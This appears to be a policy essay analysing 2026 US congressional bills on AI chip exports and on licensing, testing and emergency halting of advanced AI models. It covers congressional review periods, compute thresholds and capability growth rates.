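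Another provision would loosen controls by exempting a "trusted United States person", in practice a large American cloud company, from some licensing when it sends chips to countries that are not under an arms embargo. The company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and limit ownership by entities based in countries of concern to 10 percent.

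Khawam describes the exemption as a way to get American data centers into allied markets faster. The June text adds to the introduced bill a requirement for "robust know-your-customer standards" and leaves BIS to define them. If BIS wrote weak standards, an exempt company could rent chips abroad to the customers that the rest of the act excludes. The remote access language should therefore apply to exempt companies too.

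### Informal holds under a president who opposes the law

The OVERWATCH Act does not create the private review that gives Congress most of its influence over arms sales, and Khawam doubts one would develop. Congressional holds on arms sales persist because both branches benefit from them, but the OVERWATCH Act would restrain an administration that objects to the law's whole purpose.

There are reasons to expect the same. President Trump remains interested in Nvidia. Huang told senators that Trump called him twice while Huang was briefly away from the company, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure its board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The administration has also ignored several holds on arms sales.

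But in the best-known of those cases, Meeks, a member of the minority, placed the hold, while both committee chairs supported the sale. On chips, the Republican chairs have led the criticism. Mast published the license data, and Tim Scott got his committee's authorization to subpoena the commerce secretary. Neither publishing data nor issuing a subpoena requires a two-thirds vote. The exporter would also have a reason to settle objections early, since a joint resolution may name the buyer, the chip and the quantity, and Nvidia's customers would not want a floor debate about their purchases.

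So holds could develop under hostile committee chairs and would probably lapse under friendlier ones. Khawam thinks writing holds into law would likely be counterproductive, since they work by being voluntary and confidential. As a smaller step, Congress could require BIS to send the committees a draft file 20 or 30 days before the formal one. That would give staff time to ask questions without giving any member a veto, which *Chadha* forbids.

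### Objections and replies

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, reposted a comment calling the bill an assault on the president's authority and added, "Correct." This objection is weak as a legal argument. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has passed four comprehensive statutes on exports of civilian goods with military uses since 1949 and has banned particular exports before. A joint resolution also avoids the defect of the legislative veto struck down in *Chadha*.

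The objection is stronger as an argument about policy. A president negotiating with Beijing might want to offer chips in exchange for concessions, and the ban would rule out offering Blackwell chips. Supporters can answer that the United States did not treat security controls as negotiable until recently, and that it is harder to pressure a president into a concession the law forbids. Which argument is better depends on whether one trusts the president to negotiate a good deal, and the H20 reversals of 2025 do not inspire much confidence.

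The public campaign against the bill made a weaker argument. In the days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks, two with the same typo. Some claimed that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, approve chip sales. No version gives any member of Congress that power. Model Republic, which documented the posts, did not identify who paid for them, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

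Chipmakers' main concern is lost sales. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) asked Congress to leave chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. Khawam estimates that the ban would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips appear. The immediate loss would be much smaller, because Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

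Companies that build AI models have a different interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". His company competes with Chinese developers, so he also has a commercial stake. American companies lost orders from friendly buyers because of the satellite rules. The OVERWATCH ban applies only to adversaries, and the exemption for cloud companies would make some sales elsewhere easier.

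Khawam warns that a ban can outlast its reasons, because it reflects the threat as Congress saw it when it passed the ban, and repeal takes a new law. He sees a strong case for putting sales of even the most advanced chips through notice and review, with informal holds and no emergency waiver, so that the executive could quietly withdraw a sale that Congress disliked. He argues that the arms sale procedure has lasted 50 years partly because it sets a process rather than an outcome.

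Notice and review has never blocked a sale, so it will not keep Blackwell out of China under a president who wants to sell it. Khawam concedes that the drafters probably could not assume a cooperative executive. A rigid ban would also do less harm here than rigid controls did with satellites or computers. It covers a handful of countries and leaves out desktop machines, so BIS would not be inspecting office computers in a few years. The ban would do the most harm if Chinese factories caught up and it only deprived American companies of sales. Being unable to lift it would then be a problem, but 24 months of that seems tolerable.

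The dispute over Chinese substitutes is the hardest to settle. Sacks claimed that controls had strengthened Chinese chipmakers, but critics reply that those companies still cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Alibaba's top AI scientist said in January 2026 that the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years was at most 20 percent, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

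Sales would not necessarily slow China's effort to develop its own chips, either. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media that month that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". As an industry official, he has an interest in saying so, but Beijing has reportedly pressed buyers to take domestic chips too, which is consistent with his claim. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank, treats the American lead in chips as critical to national security.

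By Khawam's figures, using the whole H200 allowance would roughly triple China's new supply of such chips for 2026. It is hard to justify helping Chinese AI developers that much for the sake of an uncertain delay to Chinese chipmakers. The required strategy would at least force the administration to put its own estimate of that delay in writing.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to CongressDocket, which tracks legislation. Under the December version, Faisal reports, Commerce would have to require a way to track advanced AI chips abroad, by location or by inventory checks. Commerce would keep most of the important choices. Under a June text from Republican Representative Bill Huizenga, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the security mechanisms would have to be "technically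 feasible" and "cost-effective", and Commerce would first consult chipmakers and other experts. An unwilling department could reject every mechanism as too expensive. Congress could prevent that by naming a minimum method that takes effect on a fixed date unless Commerce adopts a better one. Nvidia weakened the claim that tracking is impractical when it announced on November 30 that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track processors for US government audits.

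### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking machines to China and their servicing there. China buys many of these machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls, which would put pressure on them and leave the US executive little room to delay, provided the final text defines what counts as alignment. However, negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing with a requirement for a US license, which returns the decision to the licensing officials whose discretion the OVERWATCH Act would limit. If drafters accept servicing licenses, they could at least send them to the same two committees for 30 days. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, so it will apply for these licenses. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as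 threat to global supply chains* that China had objected to the whole package.

### Where the bills stand

As of December 5, 2026, none of the three bills is law. House and Senate leaders agreed to put them in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, and on December 3 Scott gave the last approval they needed. Congressional leaders could release the full text within days. Both chambers must then pass the defense bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto.

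According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. The GAIN AI Act was dropped from last year's defense bill at this stage. This year, the committee chairs have approved the provisions, and the Nvidia inquiry has added momentum. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, though he expected concessions.

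If the defense bill passes without them, the stand-alone versions will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

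## Applying the tools to controls on AI models

Congress has passed laws on exports of physical goods, which now include chips, since 1949, but it has not passed a law on when the government may stop a company from training or releasing an AI model. Two presidents have therefore used powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Three bills from late 2026 would create a power specifically for AI models.

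### Controls without a new statute

President Biden's October 2023 order relied on the power to collect information in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which does not require a finding of scarcity as the controls in Title I do. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, who held its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Commerce proposed making these reports quarterly in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later, and Congress did not vote on either imposing or removing the reporting requirement.

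The act expires on a date Congress sets, most recently September 30, 2026, so Congress regularly has a chance to set its terms. The limits on Title I in the House committee's renewal bill would not have affected the 2023 order, which used Title VII. If Congress wants to decide whether AI developers must report, it has to say in a renewal whether the power to collect information covers them.

In June 2026 the Trump administration went much further than asking for information. Two months earlier Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Trump responded with an order asking developers to submit their most capable models for a voluntary review, lasting 30 days according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Then, on June 12, the administration used export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving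 foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. By November the company was offering the public a successor, Fable 5.2.

Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, objects mainly that the administration improvised with powers nobody had designed for AI models and gave Anthropic no due process. Whether the decision itself was wise depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was, which people dispute. The company would have struggled to challenge the order in court, because ECRA's bar on most lawsuits covers restrictions as well as approvals.

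The White House has since relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On September 29 President Trump signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

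Because the accord uses no delegated power, the checks on delegated power do not apply to it. The president needed no finding or vote, and a later president can drop the accord without anyone's approval. After the Fable order, a company might also wonder whether it is safe to refuse.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, uses the Cyber Safety Review Board to show what can happen to such arrangements. An executive order created the board, which investigated major computer intrusions. In January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved it partway through its investigation of a Chinese breach of American telephone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board does similar work after plane crashes and has lasted about sixty years, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* attributes to its basis in statute.

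### Three bills that would let the government block a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It came from a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

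The other two are newer. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on December 2. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The table's FRONTIER column comes from the July version. The MONITOR and SAFE entries come from Hashim and colleagues and from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

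| | FRONTIER (July) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block | Commerce may suspend a model's development, release or internal use | No release without approval | Commerce may block a release or issue emergency halt orders |
| Required finding | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Not reported | "Serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders |
| Who tests models | Licensed private organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
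| Reports | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Not reported | Incident reports and safety frameworks |
| Review of an order | Fast hearing at which the government must prove its case | Not reported | "Due process", no details reported |
| End date of an order | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a new finding | Not reported | Not reported |
| Role for Congress | Receives no vote; GAO reports yearly on auditors' independence | Not reported | Not reported |

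The first thing to look for in the MONITOR and SAFE texts is therefore whether a blocking order expires.

When the Export Administration Act lapsed, presidents used IEEPA to keep the same controls. The July version of FRONTIER has an unusual clause that addresses this problem. Under it, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. A president could still cite a different reason for a restriction. The bill defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. An order based on espionage or export controls might fall outside that definition, so the drafter should name ECRA, IEEPA and the Defense Production Act and say whether officials may use them to restrict a model at all.

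Congress would also have to reconcile the clause with its other bills. On the day FRONTIER was introduced, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on a proposal from Democratic Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. If both became law as written, the clause would forbid part of what Lieu's proposal allowed.

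SAFE would delegate the most. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, make companies adopt "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Courts might resist such a broad power if the wording were vague. The three dissenters in the tariff case would have exempted foreign affairs from the rule that Congress must use clear wording to grant major powers, but the case for that exemption is much weaker for limits on what an American company does in its own data centers.

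A rule that slows every developer is also a large, rare decision, so Congress would have time to vote on it. SAFE could let CAISI approve or block individual models on its own but require a joint resolution before an industry-wide cap took effect.

### If the regulator does nothing

With chips, critics mostly fear the executive will be too permissive. With models, it could err either way, by blocking a model from a company the president dislikes or by ignoring a dangerous one from a company he favors. A blocked company can sue because its injury is obvious, but it is much harder to find a plaintiff if the secretary ignores a dangerous model.

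The July version of FRONTIER does little about inaction by the Commerce secretary. Private organizations that assess the largest developers would have to alert Commerce within 72 hours if they found a catastrophic risk, but only about five companies are large enough to need such an assessor. The secretary would not have to respond. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Congress could require the secretary to answer each alert within a week, with an order or with written reasons for not issuing one, and to send the answer to the committees that oversee the department.

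MONITOR addresses inaction by requiring approval before release, so a model stays off the market until the regulator acts. This matters most for models with publicly downloadable weights, because no order can recall the copies. But a regulator that can block a model by ignoring its application has a lot of power over the applicant, and one official has already slowed chip licensing at BIS. A deadline after which a model counts as approved would limit such delays, although an overworked office would then let some models through unexamined.

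How much an approval requirement achieves therefore depends on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar proposal and suggests that, with only about five leading developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than private assessors would. Bullock expects private auditors paid by developers to compete by causing their clients the least trouble, unless a federal agency sets rules and can revoke their licenses.

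In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. SAFE comes closest to providing them, since its evaluators would be government staff.

The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, while the July version of FRONTIER provided no money. The July version also let the commerce secretary choose the new under secretary for AI security without Senate confirmation. Senators would have had no chance to question the candidate or get commitments about how the office would use its power to stop a model.

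States can also act when the federal government does not, because the president cannot veto a state's bill or fire its attorney general. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The July version of FRONTIER would have displaced state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It also had no clause ending that displacement if the federal duties were struck down. If a court had struck down the federal disclosure rules as a burden on free speech, states would still have been barred from writing their own. Similarly, after *Chadha*, the executive kept its delegated powers even though Congress had lost its vetoes.

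None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. But states have far fewer technical staff than the federal government, and a company can satisfy California's law with a thin document. Bullock gives Elon Musk's xAI as an example.

### Review periods and the speed of AI

A delay that matters little for tanks or satellites can matter a lot for AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. Dividing a legal deadline by 3.6 months gives the number of doublings it spans.

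| Period | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Voluntary review under the June 2026 order | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 45 days | First order under FRONTIER (July) | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | Final order under FRONTIER (July) | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | An annual report | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 18 months | Wait before most of SAFE takes effect | 5 | 32 times |
| 24 months | Lock on chip thresholds in the AI OVERWATCH Act | 6.7 | 100 times |

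The growth figures assume that the trend holds for two years, which is uncertain. Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger, since one new skill in biology might matter more than several doublings in the length of software tasks. But the table still shows which deadlines suit AI models. A 30-day review takes about a quarter of the doubling time, so Congress could require one without the result being badly out of date. The best public models can now do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If the trend continued through SAFE's 18-month wait, they would be doing tasks that take a person about five months of full-time work before most of the law applied.

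SAFE partly allows for this, since its emergency power would start almost immediately. Incident reports and access for government evaluators could start just as early, because neither has to wait for detailed safety standards.

Annual reports do badly on this measure. A yearly summary might still show Congress how an agency uses its powers, but it would describe models that are about three doublings out of date. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, has the same problem. It would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and, within 360 days, send Congress a detailed recommendation for regulating them, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. FRONTIER's 72-hour rule is a better template because an event triggers the report. A regulator could send Congress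 a notice whenever a test finds a new dangerous ability and keep the annual report for totals.

A 24-month lock makes sense for chips that go to a few hostile countries. A technical standard for models locked for that long would end up governing systems a hundred times more capable, by METR's measure, than those it was written for. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that supports the private verifiers in FRONTIER, warned of AI rules that "freezing them in place won't work", in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. This is a good argument against fixed technical standards but a much weaker one against fixed procedures, because a duty to make a written finding, or to let an order expire after 45 days, does not become obsolete when models improve.

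### The 10^26 threshold

The 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Almost three years later, the July version of FRONTIER used the same threshold to define which companies are frontier developers. This threshold lets a developer know before training whether the law will apply.

A limit of 10^26 training operations no longer identifies the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Better methods let developers get more from the same amount of computing. If such methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a model just under the limit could do what once took nearly 8 × 10^26 operations.

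FRONTIER places its duties on the developer, so a company that trains even one model above the limit must report. A company whose models are all below the limit would have no duties under this test. Commerce might also be unable to halt that company's models, if the emergency power uses the same definition.

As the computer export limits of the 1990s aged, they threatened to catch ordinary machines, whereas a fixed limit on models lets more and more capable systems through. The bill gives Commerce the power to raise the threshold, which suggests that the drafters had the older problem in mind. The Canary Institute essay asks the sponsors to let Commerce lower it instead. Since cheaper computing could also bring small, harmless projects above the limit, Commerce probably needs to be able to move it both ways. Congress could let Commerce lower the threshold at once but require notice and a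 waiting period before raising it.

Spending is a useful second test. The Great American AI Act counted only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no customers could have trained advanced models without having any duties under it. The essay gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup worth $32 billion. FRONTIER added a test of spending on AI development that applies regardless of how a company accounts for it. Under the July version, a developer above the computing limit would have more duties once it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI over 36 months. Congress could drop the computing limit from that test, then use the results of safety tests to decide which models need approval. A small team that adapts someone else's published model could still fall outside the spending test, since it may spend very little.

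### Emergency orders that expire

A 30-day congressional review is too slow for an order to stop a model that is already attacking hospitals. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a draft bill with emergency powers, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued more generally that where necessary the government must be ready to "intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency", as quoted in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*.

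Requiring a vote or a court ruling before an order takes effect would be a mistake, but the executive was able to act against Fable 5 in one day without either. The June order set no deadline for officials to justify the restriction or end it, and the July version of FRONTIER adds one.

If that version had been law on June 12, the secretary could have issued a provisional order against Fable 5 after explaining in writing why it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That order would have expired on July 27. A final order starting that day would have expired on October 25 unless the secretary made a new finding. Anthropic would have had a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case, and the secretary would have had to lift the order early if the danger passed. Ignoring the order would have cost the company up to $10 million a day for each violation.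 Because people disagreed about how serious the vulnerability was, the administration might have lost at the hearing or settled for a narrower restriction.

The weak point is that a commerce secretary could renew a halt order every 90 days on the secretary's own findings, just as presidents have renewed national emergencies for decades on theirs. The hearing would help, because a company losing sales has the money and the motive to contest each renewal. Congress could add a firmer limit by requiring a joint resolution to keep an order in force beyond the first 135 days, which would give both chambers enough time to hold hearings and vote.

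That limit could also end an order that is still needed if leaders in either chamber refused to schedule the vote. A guaranteed vote reduces the risk but does not remove it, since each chamber can suspend its own rules. In case no vote is held, the statute could let a federal court extend the order for 90 days if the government proves that the danger remains. A judge would decide a question of fact in a dispute between two parties, which avoids the problem in *Chadha*.

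The executive also needs a reason to accept such limits. Bullock reports that senior officials have considered mandatory approval of models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Only Congress could give clear authority for that, which gives members leverage like they had when presidents asked for new wartime powers. They lose some of that leverage each time the administration gets what it wants from export controls or voluntary promises.

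Congress has been slow to legislate on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help three proposals whose sponsors are almost all Democrats. The proposals will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, and so far only one Republican, Maloy, has signed on to any of them.
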